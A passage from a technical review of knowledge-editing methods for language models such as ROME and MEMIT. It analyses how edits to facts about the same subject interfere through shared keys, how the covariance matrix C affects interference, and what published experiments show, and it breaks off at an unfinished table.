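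Both datasets use invented facts, though, so they don't show how badly real updates would interfere, and they may overstate the problem. The new objects in these datasets are mostly unrelated. When a footballer moves abroad, his club, league and home city change together, and the values the editor computes for them may be partly similar. As the equations show, edits with similar values can share a key with less interference.

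### Editors with little left to lose

Duan and colleagues compared six editors and concluded that only the mainstream locate-then-edit methods suffer from this interference. The evidence that the other methods avoid it is weak, because those editors already performed worse on edits to different subjects, which left little room for a further drop when the edits shared a subject.

PMET computes keys much as MEMIT does, so it should suffer from the same collision, and on three models in the table above its success roughly halves when the edits share a subject. On GPT-J it scores 0.26 when the edits are all about John Smith and 0.25 when they are about distinct people. This doesn't show that PMET is immune to key collision on GPT-J, because it hardly works there in either case. Fine-tuning also scores only 0.23 to 0.28 on the two Qwen models, whether or not the edits share a subject, so those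 results don't show immunity either.

The fine-tuning results on the other two models are better evidence, because fine-tuning scored high enough there with distinct subjects for a drop to show. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.73 with distinct subjects and 0.67 with John Smith, while MEMIT fell from 0.99 to 0.38. On GPT-J, fine-tuning did slightly better with John Smith than with distinct subjects. In both models, it stored more facts about him than MEMIT did.

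Fine-tuning preserved only about a quarter of the unrelated facts that Dong and colleagues tested in those two models, whether the edits shared a subject or not. Still, the comparison shows that one layer's weights can take many new facts about one man without the collapse seen under MEMIT. This is probably because fine-tuning lowers the error on the whole sentence, while MEMIT writes its change for the subject's last token only. The weights that fine-tuning adjusts also process the words after the name, such as "father" or "doctoral advisor", where the inputs differ between facts. Dong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

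In *SetKE*, Wei, Yu and colleagues edited 500 ordinary CounterFact facts and 500 "overlapping" ones, which share two of their three elements with another fact. ROME's efficacy fell from 99.6% on the ordinary facts to 74.3% on the overlapping ones, and MEMIT's fell from 94.2% to 70.1%. Efficacy also fell for MEND, which doesn't use closed-form keys, from 95.6% to 86.9%.

MEND's fall shows that some kind of overlap between facts can hurt it, but not that a shared subject does, so it isn't clear evidence against the view that only editors of the ROME type suffer. Of the 10,000 CounterFact records that Wei and colleagues classified, 9,376 share a relation and an object with another record, and only 315 share a subject and a relation. Records of the first kind have different subjects, such as two people with the same native language. Records of the second kind give different answers to the same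 question, such as which continent the Roman Empire was in, and no editor can make both answers the most probable one. Neither kind matches the example of James's team and citizenship, which are two different relations of one subject.

### Which edit suffers

Duan and colleagues tested whether later edits destroy earlier ones or themselves fail. They compared sequences whose first and last edits had the same subject with sequences where those two edits had different subjects, using ROME, MEMIT and PMET on all three models, again with 30 repeats. The first edit ended with a much lower score when the last one shared its subject.

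In both conditions, the editor writes the first fact into an untouched model, so the fact should take hold equally well on average. Any difference at the end must come from something later in the sequence. Because the sequences are equally long, the comparison also controls for the slow forgetting that happens whatever the subjects are. This experiment gives the most direct evidence in this section that an edit to James's citizenship can undo an edit to his team. The score cannot show whether the first edit's change was erased from the matrix or is still there but outweighed.

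Duan and colleagues also attribute their batch results to later edits interfering with earlier ones, which can't be right because no edit in a batch comes first. Dong and colleagues' results with John Smith look like the mutual weakening that the equations predict.

### Damage to facts nobody edited

Standard locality scores make same-subject editing look harmless, or even safer than different-subject editing. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, MEMIT's specificity was between 0.98 and 1.00 when the edits were all about John Smith, and between 0.82 and 0.93 when they were about different people. They attribute the high same-subject scores to the failed edits, since an editor that writes little into the model has little effect on other facts.

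That is probably only part of the reason. A modified MEMIT from the same paper, which computes one joint value for all facts about a subject, stored about twice as many of the John Smith facts, yet its specificity stayed within 0.01 of the original's. Another possible explanation is that the John Smith edits all share one key, so the update disturbs another person's facts only to the extent that that person's key overlaps with John Smith's. Edits to 100 different people use 100 keys, and another person's key could overlap with any of them.

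The prompts test the capital of America or somebody else's father, but no unedited facts about John Smith. In *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) measured how edits affect a subject's unedited facts, using models whose entire knowledge they controlled.

Takahashi and colleagues invented a world of 200 entities and 50 relations, gave each entity and relation five interchangeable names, and trained small GPT-2-style models on three-token sentences made up of a subject, a relation, and an object. Some models learned a "uniform" graph, in which every pair of entities was equally likely to be linked. Others learned a "power-law" graph, in which a few entities had very many links, as in real data. After training, the models answered over 99% of all questions correctly. The researchers then used ROME to change the object of one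 fact at a time and checked the other facts.

Because the subject is a single token at the start of the sentence, all facts about it have exactly the same key. Facts with the edited relation but another subject have a different key. After an edit, over 99% of the facts about other subjects with the same relation stayed correct in every model. A far smaller share of the facts about the edited subject stayed correct, as the second column below shows. The last two columns give the average size of the change that the edit made to the layer's output.

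| Graph and number of layers | Same-subject facts still correct | Push on same-subject facts | Push on same-relation facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 6 | 57% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Uniform, 12 | 40% | 8.4 | 5.3 |
| Uniform, 24 | 36% | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Power-law, 6 | 48% | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Power-law, 12 | 25% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Power-law, 24 | 17% | 5.9 | 4.7 |

The push was always larger on facts about the edited subject, as the equations predict. Takahashi and colleagues attribute the damage to this difference, but the sizes of the pushes do not fit that explanation well. In the 24-layer power-law model, the push on facts about other subjects was 80% as large on average, yet nearly all of those facts survived, while five in six facts about the edited subject did not. In deeper models, the two pushes are closer in size, but the damage to facts about the edited subject is worse. The damage must therefore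 depend on something besides the average size of the push.

In the 12-layer power-law model, the original object was still more probable than the edit's new object for 82% of the same-subject facts, yet it was the model's answer for only 25%. The model therefore answered with a third entity for at least 57% of these facts. The edit disrupted the subject's other facts more than it spread its new object to them. Duan and colleagues show a similar failure in their example of James, where the model names Phoenix instead of his old team, the Lakers, or his new one, the Warriors.

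Duan and colleagues count an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one. An edit can pass this test even when the model's actual answer is neither of the two, so their scores may understate how often one edit about a subject spoils another. Dong and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the model to produce the right answer.

Takahashi and colleagues also found that, in the power-law models, editing an entity with more links reduced accuracy more, with rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.94. In the uniform models the correlations were only 0.26 to 0.33. We would expect a strong correlation if an edit damages its subject's other facts, because a subject with many facts has more that can be damaged. If the same pattern held in real models, a careless edit about a famous person would do more harm than one about an obscure person.

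These models are very different from Llama or GPT-J. They were trained only on the invented facts, each name is a single token, and ROME edits the first layer. The experiment also makes only one edit at a time, so it measures damage to facts learned in training, not to earlier edits. But both kinds of damage involve changing the output for a key that other facts depend on.

### Shared keys or merely related facts

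Two facts about James have the same key and are also related in meaning. Most comparisons so far change both the key and the relatedness at once. Duan and colleagues call the effect "related knowledge perturbation", which suggests that relatedness is the cause, although they attribute it to the shared keys.

To support that view, they used MEMIT to edit pairs of facts in GPT-J and plotted the success of the first edit against the cosine similarity of the two keys. Pairs about one subject had similarities close to 1 and clearly lower success than pairs about different subjects. This doesn't establish that similar keys cause the interference, because the pairs with similar keys were also the pairs about one subject, and those could interfere for some other reason. Plain cosine similarity is also a rough guide, since the update rules depend on the angle between keys after whitening.

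Dong and colleagues' two lists have the same relations and objects, and differ only in that all the facts on one list concern the same man. The drop therefore can't come from a tendency of "father" and "doctoral advisor" to interfere with each other regardless of subject, which rules out one version of the relatedness explanation.

Their next experiment kept the man and changed the keys, by putting the relation in front of his name ("The name of the father of John Smith is Bob"). Editing Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found the lowest success with identical keys, higher success at a distance of about 10, and the highest at about 25, which is typical of different people. (The paper calls this a negative correlation between distance and success, but it is a positive one.)

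The reworded batch contains the same facts about the same man, so storing many facts about one person does not by itself explain why the original batch did worse. The original wording also doesn't seem hard to edit in itself, since MEMIT reached 1.00 with it on distinct people. The keys are the obvious remaining difference, which makes the rewording test the best evidence in either paper that key collision causes failed edits in a batch. However, the test covers only three distances in one model, and the new word order changes more than the key. It also means the model has already processed the relation by the subject's last token, which might make the value easier to find.

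Takahashi and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Facts that shared the edited relation but not the subject had different keys, and the edit barely changed them. Relatedness without a shared key therefore did almost no harm, at least when the facts had the relation in common.

Relatedness does seem to matter among facts that share a key. Takahashi and colleagues found that the damaged facts about an edited subject had relations more similar to the edited relation than the undamaged facts did. In the 6-layer uniform model, the average similarity was 0.59 for damaged facts and 0.49 for the rest, and the other five models showed similar or smaller gaps in the same direction. All these facts have the same key, so the key can't explain why an edit damages only some of them. A change that makes the model name a new employer may well disturb its answer about someone's profession more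 than its answer about their height.

They report two further differences, which are weaker evidence. The objects of damaged facts tended to lie in more crowded regions of the model's representation space, but most of the differences were tiny, and the 6-layer uniform model showed the opposite pattern. Damaged facts also had more "distorted" representations, meaning that the final output moved further for a given change at the subject. Facts affected by the same edit have the same change at the subject, so this measure mostly shows that the answers that changed were those whose outputs moved most.

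A natural next test would reverse Dong and colleagues' rewording by keeping the subjects different and making the keys alike. Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky have nearly the same key in GPT-J's first layer. If key collision is the cause, editing one man's native language in that layer should interfere with editing the other's profession.

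## Measurements of keys and covariance inside models

Edits to different subjects can coexist only if the subjects have different keys. Two groups have measured how much the keys differ, and their results seem to conflict. Hu and colleagues find that the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal after whitening but not before. Liu and colleagues, in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, find that the keys are nearly orthogonal even before whitening and conclude that editors don't need $C$.

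### Interference coefficients in eleven models

Hu and colleagues studied three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of Llama-2, along with GPT-J, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 128 facts at random from those in CounterFact that all these models complete correctly. They recorded each fact's key at the subject's last token in every layer and estimated $C$ from Wikipedia. For every ordered pair of facts, they computed the interference coefficient, the share of one edit's change that reaches another key. If all the keys were perfectly separate, the 128 by 128 matrix of coefficients would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

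No layer of any model was that clean. Most off-diagonal values were near zero, but a few were very large. The table shows results for the first layer (layer 0) of four models. The third column gives the typical coefficient size for unrelated keys, $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the last column gives the 20th-largest of the 16,256 off-diagonal coefficients.

| Model | Entries per key | Expected for unrelated keys | Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, both directions | 20th-largest coefficient |
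|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3,072 | 0.018 | 0.98 and 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5,120 | 0.014 | 0.95 and 0.94 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 16,384 | 0.008 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.07 |

The sample includes the University of Washington twice, once as "based in" Seattle and once as "located in" Seattle. The coefficient between the two entries is 1.00 in all four models, which confirms that facts about one subject share a key when the subject comes first.

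In the GPT-2 family, larger models have less overlap between subjects. The 20th-largest coefficient falls from 0.61 to 0.35, while the value expected for unrelated keys barely changes, so wider keys alone don't explain the drop.

In Pythia and Llama-2, larger models have higher kurtosis, which Hu and colleagues interpret as a sign of weaker overlap. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is high when a distribution has a narrow peak and a few extreme values.

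That reading is risky because halving every coefficient would leave the kurtosis unchanged, and a few extreme pairs can determine it almost alone. In GPT-J's first layer, 14 off-diagonal coefficients equal 1.00. If the rest followed a normal distribution of the expected size, the kurtosis would be about 1,000 with those 14 and 3 without them.

Kurtosis rises if the extreme coefficients stay the same while the others shrink, so the comparison between model sizes may well be right. The comparison between layers is less reliable. Hu and colleagues infer from the lower kurtosis in later layers that subjects overlap more there, but kurtosis would also fall if the near-identical pairs in layer 0 became less similar in later layers, which would mean less overlap. They list the pairs with the largest coefficients only for layer 0, whereas MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J.

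### Names with the same ending

The subject pairs with a coefficient of 1.00 in GPT-J look oddly matched. They include Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from rival companies. Hu and colleagues suggest that such subjects are nevertheless closely related.

GPT-J's design offers a simpler explanation. Most transformers run attention first and then the MLP, but GPT-J runs both in parallel on the same input. Its first MLP receives each token before attention has mixed in any context, so the first-layer key for a name depends only on the name's last token. All seven pairs with a coefficient of 1.00 end alike: Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, Trabaud and Rambaud, Ulyanov and Nekrasov, 8.1 and 10.1, and three pairs that end in the same place name. The next-highest coefficient is only 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. Those names end in the same digits but probably not in the same token,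 because only one has a space before the digits.

The overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky in GPT-J thus comes from spelling. An edit to that layer would affect every name with the same last token. We can infer little from this overlap about layers 3 to 8, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name.

In GPT-2, attention runs before the first MLP, so even the first-layer key contains some context. First-layer keys overlap for related products whose names end differently. In GPT-2 Small, the coefficient is 0.61 both for the Nokia N70 and N80 and for Windows 95 and Windows 2000.

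No one seems to have tested whether edits to GPT-J's same-ending pairs interfere, but Liu, Liu and Li (2026) ran a similar test in *BetaEdit*. They made 300 sequential CounterFact edits, either at the subject's last token or at the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". The figures below show the share of edits that succeeded in runs where nothing protected earlier edits.

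| Model | Edit at subject's last token | Edit at prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 82.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-J | 96.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.7% | 26.3% |

*BetaEdit* attributes the drop to interference, since many prompts end in the same word. If so, edits to different subjects interfere when their keys are similar, as the equations predict. However, the paper does not report how similar the keys at "is" were. Editing at the end of the question also lowered ROME's accuracy in *Everything is Editable*, so some of the drop may be unrelated to key similarity.

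### Keys that are almost orthogonal without whitening

Liu and colleagues measured plain cosine similarity between the keys of different subjects, using 200 samples from S2RKE, the benchmark with several facts per subject. The average was 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed near zero in layers 7 to 11 and in the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

They argue from this that $C$ is redundant. Suppose an editor replaces $C$ with the identity matrix $I$. For a batch of edited keys $K$ with residuals $R$, the change in an unrelated key's output is then

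$$\Delta W\,k_{\text{old}} = R\,K^\top\left(I + KK^\top\right)^{-1}k_{\text{old}} = R\left(I + K^\top K\right)^{-1}K^\top k_{\text{old}}$$

If $k_{\text{old}}$ is orthogonal to every edited key, $K^\top k_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the output does not change. This argument is correct for exact orthogonality, but it leaves open how much damage the remaining overlap of 0.04 or 0.11 does.

Hu and colleagues also compared keys before and after whitening, but only in the last layer of two models. After whitening, the angles between keys clustered around 90 degrees. Before whitening, they showed no such tendency. The two studies differ in almost every respect:

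| | Hu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both tuned to follow instructions |
| Layer | Last | 8, the last edited layer |
| Facts | 128 from CounterFact | 200 from S2RKE |
| Statistic | Distribution of angles | Average cosine |

The disagreement most likely comes from the choice of layer. In the last layer the model is about to predict the next word, and the same few words can follow almost any name, so the keys of different subjects may well become similar there. Editing methods change much earlier layers, so layer 8 is the more relevant place to measure. The choice of statistic could also matter, because an average can be near zero even when many pairs overlap strongly.

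If we scale every key to length 1, the average cosine over a large set of pairs equals the squared length of the mean key. A value of 0.11 means that about 11% of a typical key's squared length lies along one direction that all the subjects share. Because of this shared direction, an editor without $C$ would apply part of every edit to every other subject.

ROME and MEMIT use $C$, so the whitened coefficient determines how much of one edit reaches another key. If the identity matrix replaces $C$, the raw overlap determines this instead. The raw cosines therefore can't be used to estimate how much MEMIT disturbs other subjects, only how much an editor without $C$ would. For such an editor, about 4% of each edit's change would reach an unrelated subject in Qwen2.5-7B and about 11% in Llama-3.1-8B, if keys have similar lengths. With ideal whitening, the typical figure would be below 1% in both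 models.

For one edit, even 11% is probably harmless, but the difference from ideal whitening grows with the number of subjects edited. After 100 sequential edits to different subjects, with residuals of equal length at right angles to one another, an unrelated output in Llama-3.1-8B would move by at least 1.1 times the length of one residual, compared with 0.08 times that length under ideal whitening.

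The published test of editing without $C$ involves few edits at a time. Liu and colleagues propose an editor, RoSE, that replaces $C$ with the identity matrix and writes all the facts about one subject together. They compared it with MEMIT-Merge, Dong and colleagues' version of MEMIT, which also computes one joint value per subject but keeps $C$. The table gives locality, the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly.

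| Model | Unedited | MEMIT-Merge, with $C$ | RoSE, without $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.3% | 63.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.0% | 64.9% | 64.8% |

RoSE does little damage, which supports the claim that an editor can omit $C$ when it edits one subject. But it loses more than MEMIT-Merge in all three models (0.5 points against 0.1 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example). RoSE also computes its values differently and stores more of the edits, so the missing $C$ may not account for the whole gap. These results don't cover edits to hundreds or thousands of subjects at once, which Meng and colleagues designed MEMIT to handle.

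### Similar subjects

Keys are no longer nearly orthogonal when their subjects resemble each other. Liu and colleagues found that the raw cosine rises to around 0.5 for pairs such as the iPhone 11 and the iPhone 16. They edited Qwen2.5-7B to complete "iPhone 16 was released by" with "Elon Musk", then asked who released the iPhone 11. The model named Musk or his company Tesla whether or not the editor used $C$.

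This is a single example, and the paper does not report the whitened coefficient for the pair. If the coefficient stayed near 0.5 after whitening, the iPhone 11 would receive half of the edit's change. Two half-strength edits to one subject also compete with each other, but the iPhone 11 receives only one change, so half may be enough to alter the answer.

Interference is therefore a matter of degree. Edits to James's team and his citizenship have identical keys and interfere most, while edits to most pairs of people interfere little. Successive versions of a product fall in between, and namesakes such as the two Presidents Bush, whom Liu and colleagues also examined, may too.

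### What would settle the dispute

Someone would need to compute raw cosines and whitened coefficients for the same subjects, in the same model and in the layers that editing methods change. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would mean measuring a few hundred subjects in layers 4 to 8 and reporting the full distributions as well as the averages. The sample should include product versions, namesakes and names with the same ending.

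A second step would be to edit some of these subjects twice, once with $C$ and once with the identity matrix, using the same target values, and see which other subjects change. The most useful pairs would be those for which the two measures disagree. If a pair has a high raw cosine but a low whitened coefficient, editing one subject should change the other only with the identity matrix. Repeating the comparison with one, a hundred and several thousand edited subjects would show whether $C$ matters only when many subjects are edited.

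### The rank of C and how many keys it needs

Liu and colleagues go further and claim that a new subject's key lies in the null space of $C$, the set of directions in which ordinary keys have no component. The editor AlphaEdit projects each update onto this null space so that old outputs stay the same, and Liu and colleagues use their claim to argue that AlphaEdit does unnecessary work.

The claim conflicts with *BetaEdit*, which reports that $C$ typically has full rank, so ordinary keys have some component in every direction and the true null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit therefore treats eigenvalues of $C$ below a cut-off, such as 0.02, as zero. Since they are not zero, each edit slightly changes the outputs for old keys. Over 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, *BetaEdit* found that these changes kept growing, often beyond those caused by MEMIT.

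The cosines that Liu and colleagues measured also argue against the null-space claim. Along the direction of a given key, the average squared component of the other keys is proportional to the average squared cosine, if all keys have the same length. Dividing by the value for an average direction, $1/d$, gives

$$d \cdot \overline{\cos^2} \;\ge\; d \cdot \left(\overline{\cos}\right)^2$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, with $d = 18{,}944$ and an average cosine of 0.04, the right-hand side is about 30. For Llama-3.1-8B, with $d = 14{,}336$ and an average cosine of 0.11, it is about 170. So although pairs of keys are nearly orthogonal on average, a subject's key tends to point in a direction where other subjects' keys have much larger components than usual. This calculation gives no reason to expect a null space, though it covers only keys at the ends of names, while $C$ also includes ordinary words.

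An estimate of $C$ built from outer products of keys has an inverse only if it includes at least as many independent keys as a key has entries, which is 16,384 for GPT-J. The original MEMIT setup used about 44 million tokens per layer, and collecting their keys for GPT-J's edited layers took 36 hours on one GPU. In *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether much smaller samples suffice, using batches of 1 to 1,024 CounterFact edits.

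Using only the minimum number of keys made editing worse. Twice the minimum gave almost the same results as the full sample in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For GPT-J, that is about 32,000 keys, less than 0.1% of the original number. Llama-2-7B needed about ten times the minimum for MEMIT to work reliably. With fewer keys and batches under ten, the matrix sometimes had no inverse, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the sampled keys were highly correlated.

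An estimate from so few keys is crude. If the keys are independent and their true variance is equal in all directions, then by random matrix theory, the estimated variance ranges from 0.09 to 2.9 times the true value, depending on the direction, when there are twice as many keys as entries in each key. With ten times as many, it still ranges from 0.47 to 1.7 times the true value. Since MEMIT works about as well with such estimates, it probably needs only the rough shape of $C$, such as the few directions in which ordinary keys are largest. This doesn't show that editors can omit $C$, because Gupta and colleagues never removed it. Their CounterFact edits also provide little evidence about facts that share a key.

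### One subject in several languages

A subject's key changes when its name is translated. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited facts in English and asked about them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Interference is welcome here, because an English edit should also change the answer in German. They measured how much of the edit carries over to the other language using the same coefficient as Hu and colleagues, computed between the English key and the key in that language.

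In Llama-3.1-8B, the coefficient for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. The same person can therefore have almost unrelated keys in two languages, so edits that share a subject will not necessarily interfere.

Verma and colleagues stress that the spread of an edit depends on similarity under $C$, not on raw cosine similarity. For ROME this follows from the update rule, so the ROME result can't be used to test whether $C$ is necessary. They estimated $C$ from about 400,000 tokens of English Wikipedia. That is about 28 tokens per entry of the key vector in Llama-3.1-8B, well above the minimum of ten per entry that sufficed for Llama-2-7B.

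They also trained the model to give a subject similar internal states across languages, which raised the coefficients sharply. The table shows the effect on ROME edits at layer 20, with efficacy measured on CounterFact prompts in the other language.

| Language | Coefficient before | Coefficient after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
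| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

After the training, more of each edit reached the other language, but success rose clearly only for Urdu and Chinese, and it fell for German. The behavioural scores are a poor test because ROME scored only 50.8% even in English before the training, and the training reduced the model's accuracy on a language-understanding test by 4 to 8 points.

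The direction of the change seems to be the main obstacle. Verma and colleagues compared the residual of each English edit with the one that an edit in the other language would have used. On average, the two were about 63 degrees apart for German and 73 to 77 degrees apart for the other languages. Choosing the best of seven layers for each fact reduced the mismatch only slightly.

They also looked at MEMIT batches of 50 facts, where an English edit about one subject can affect another subject's key in the other language. They compared the overall size of the between-subject coefficients with that of the within-subject coefficients. There are 49 times as many between-subject coefficients, so a ratio of 7 would mean that individual coefficients of both kinds are typically the same size. The ratio was between 4 and 5 for German and between 8 and 20 for Hindi and Urdu. An English edit about one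 person would therefore affect another person's Hindi key at least as strongly as the same person's.

That happens partly because the coefficients within one subject are so small for Hindi and Urdu. Another likely reason is that $C$ was estimated from English text. Whitening evens out the directions that English keys have in common, but Hindi keys may share other directions that are rare in English, and $C^{-1}$ would stretch those. If so, how well $C$ separates two subjects depends on whether their keys resemble the keys from the text used to estimate it.

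## Whether gradients for facts about one subject are orthogonal

MEMIT-Merge avoids key collision by optimising a single value for James's team and his citizenship together. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu and colleagues argue that such joint values are fragile because the gradients for the different facts are nearly orthogonal. A fact's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the value raises that fact's loss fastest, and the editor moves the value in the opposite direction. They argue that if two facts' gradients are at right angles, very few values suit both, and a slight disturbance can stop the chosen value from working.

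Their measurements support the claim that the gradients are nearly orthogonal. The evidence that orthogonality causes the fragility is much weaker.

### Conflict scores

Liu and colleagues compared the gradients for pairs of facts that share a subject but have different relations, using 200 samples from S2RKE. Their conflict score is one minus the cosine of the two gradients. It averaged 0.92 to 0.96 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.85 to 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B, which correspond to cosines of 0.04 to 0.08 and about 0.10 to 0.15.

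A score of 0.96 means the gradients are nearly orthogonal, since the scale runs from 0 to 2 and a score of 1 means that a small step for one fact neither helps nor harms the other. Research on training one model for several tasks usually reserves the word "conflict" for gradients that point against each other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) attributes poor training to the combination of such gradients with high curvature and one gradient being much larger than the other. Its method, PCGrad, removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to editing in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*. The rule acts only when the inner product is negative, so it would not change a pair with a score of 0.96.

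The cosines are slightly higher than chance would give. If gradients pointed in random directions in Qwen's 3,584-dimensional value space, the cosine of a pair would typically be about $1/\sqrt{3584} = 0.017$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the average over many pairs would be close to zero. An average of 0.04 to 0.08 means that the gradients tend to point in slightly similar directions. In Llama, with 4,096 dimensions, the typical size would be 0.016, and the measured averages are six to ten times that.

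Real gradients don't point in random directions, however, and some of this agreement may come from a direction that all gradients at that layer share. Comparing facts about different subjects in the same way would test this, but Liu and colleagues report scores only for facts about the same subject, so it is unclear whether a shared subject makes gradients more orthogonal, less so or neither.

A plausible reason for the low cosines is that the gradients for James's new team and his new country start from the vectors of two unrelated words. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) traced gradients back from the model's output. At the top of the network, the gradient is a weighted sum of token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens, and the target token's embedding dominates it. Residual connections carry this vector back to earlier layers. This result concerns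 the last token of the prompt, though, and the gradient reaches James's name only after passing back through attention, which could change its direction. If the explanation is right, two facts with the same object, such as being born in Paris and working in Paris, should have better aligned gradients.

### Different keys and different value gradients

The gradients so far are for the value. The gradient for the matrix $W$ also depends on the key. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of fact $i$'s loss with respect to the output $Wk_i$. As Katz and colleagues explain, the gradient with respect to $W$ is the outer product $g_ik_i^\top$. Multiplying two such matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

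$$\langle g_1k_1^\top,\; g_2k_2^\top\rangle = (g_1^\top g_2)\,(k_1^\top k_2)$$

The cosines multiply in the same way. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this identity to compare training examples without computing their full gradients, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the identity as a sum over layers.

Two weight gradients can therefore be orthogonal because the keys are orthogonal or because the value gradients are. These cases have different consequences for an edit. A gradient step of size $\eta$ for the first fact changes $W$ by $-\eta\, g_1k_1^\top$, which moves the second fact's output by

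$$-\eta\,(k_1^\top k_2)\,g_1$$

The first edit's effect on the second fact's output does not depend on the second value gradient, $g_2$. The edit leaves that output unchanged only if the two facts' keys are orthogonal. If the keys are identical, the output moves by the full amount, whatever the angle between $g_1$ and $g_2$.

| Keys | Value gradients | Second fact's output | Second fact's loss after a very small step |
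|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | Any | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Identical | Aligned | Moves in full | Falls |
| Identical | Orthogonal | Moves in full | Unchanged |
| Identical | Opposed | Moves in full | Rises |

James's team and Messi's citizenship belong in the first row, while James's team and his own citizenship belong approximately in the third. The weight gradients are nearly orthogonal in both cases. Keys for different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B have an average cosine of 0.04, so the weight gradients for a typical pair of facts about different people would have a cosine of at most about 0.04, even if their value gradients were identical. That is no higher than the cosines Liu and colleagues found for facts about one subject. Edits to different subjects mostly don't interfere with each other, so orthogonal weight gradients alone can't explain why edits to one subject do.

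The identity is exact only when the gradient reaches $W$ through a single token, as it does when an editor changes the output at the subject's last token. In ordinary fine-tuning, the weight gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token of the prompt. Liu and colleagues' pseudocode takes gradients with respect to the value, while one of their formulas takes them with respect to the model's parameters. At the subject's last token, both give the same cosine because the keys are the same.

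ROME and MEMIT do not take gradient steps on $W$ but write in a whole residual, $r_1$. For ROME, the first-order change in the second fact's loss, meaning the part proportional to the size of the edit, is

$$p(k_1,k_2)\;g_2^\top r_1$$

where $p$ is the interference coefficient, which is 1 for a shared key. This first-order harm depends on the angle between the second fact's gradient and the first edit's whole residual. A residual is the result of many optimisation steps, and its direction can differ a good deal from that of any single gradient. Liu and colleagues do not report the angle between gradients and residuals.

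### Small steps and large steps

Suppose an editor has already changed James's team in a model and now edits his citizenship. If the second change is orthogonal to the gradient for his team, a very small step along it barely affects the team edit. But making the model state a new country takes a larger change, and the gradient for his team shifts along the way, so the citizenship edit can still interfere with the team edit.

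Nguyen and colleagues derive a bound that separates the effects of small and large steps. They measure an edit's margin $m$, the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. If the margin is $\gamma$ after the edit and a later edit changes the parameters by $\Delta$, then

$$m \;\ge\; \gamma + \nabla m^\top \Delta - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ is an upper limit on the curvature nearby. They apply this to low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that they train in place of the model's own, but the same expansion holds for a value vector.

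Orthogonality removes the middle term but leaves the last one, which grows with the square of the change's length. As a hypothetical example, let $\gamma = 2$, so that the new team is about seven times as probable as the old one, and let $\kappa = 0.01$. A later change of length 10 that is exactly orthogonal to the gradient reduces the margin by at most 0.5, but one of length 20 can reduce it to zero.

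After a successful edit, the angle between the gradients may matter even less. In Katz and colleagues' analysis, the weight on the target token's embedding is the token's probability minus one. Once the model assigns James's new team a probability of 0.99, that weight is only −0.01, so the whole gradient is small. A small step in any direction would then do little harm. Damage from a later edit would have to come mostly from the size of the change and the curvature of the loss in that direction.

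Because nobody knows the direction of future edits, Nguyen and colleagues try to increase the margin and reduce the curvature during training. When they revised the same facts repeatedly, the model lost 27.5% of unrelated knowledge with their method, compared with 46.1% with the strongest baseline. This fits the idea that curvature matters, although the method changes several things at once and the test does not separately measure other facts about the edited subject.

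Some editors for long sequences of edits, such as O-Edit and KDE, impose orthogonality to protect earlier edits. By the equations above, this prevents a new edit from changing an old fact's output only if the orthogonality is on the key side.

### Measuring the tolerance radius

Liu and colleagues measure fragility by the tolerance radius $R$. They add a random vector of length $\rho$ to an optimised value, which passes if the model still gives the new object a probability of at least 0.9 on the original prompt. They try ten random vectors at each length and require a success rate above 90%, so all ten must pass. $R$ is the largest $\rho$ that passes, found by increasing $\rho$ in steps of 1.0 for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama. The figures below are averages over 200 samples.

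| Model | $R$, one fact edited alone | $R$, several facts sharing one value | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
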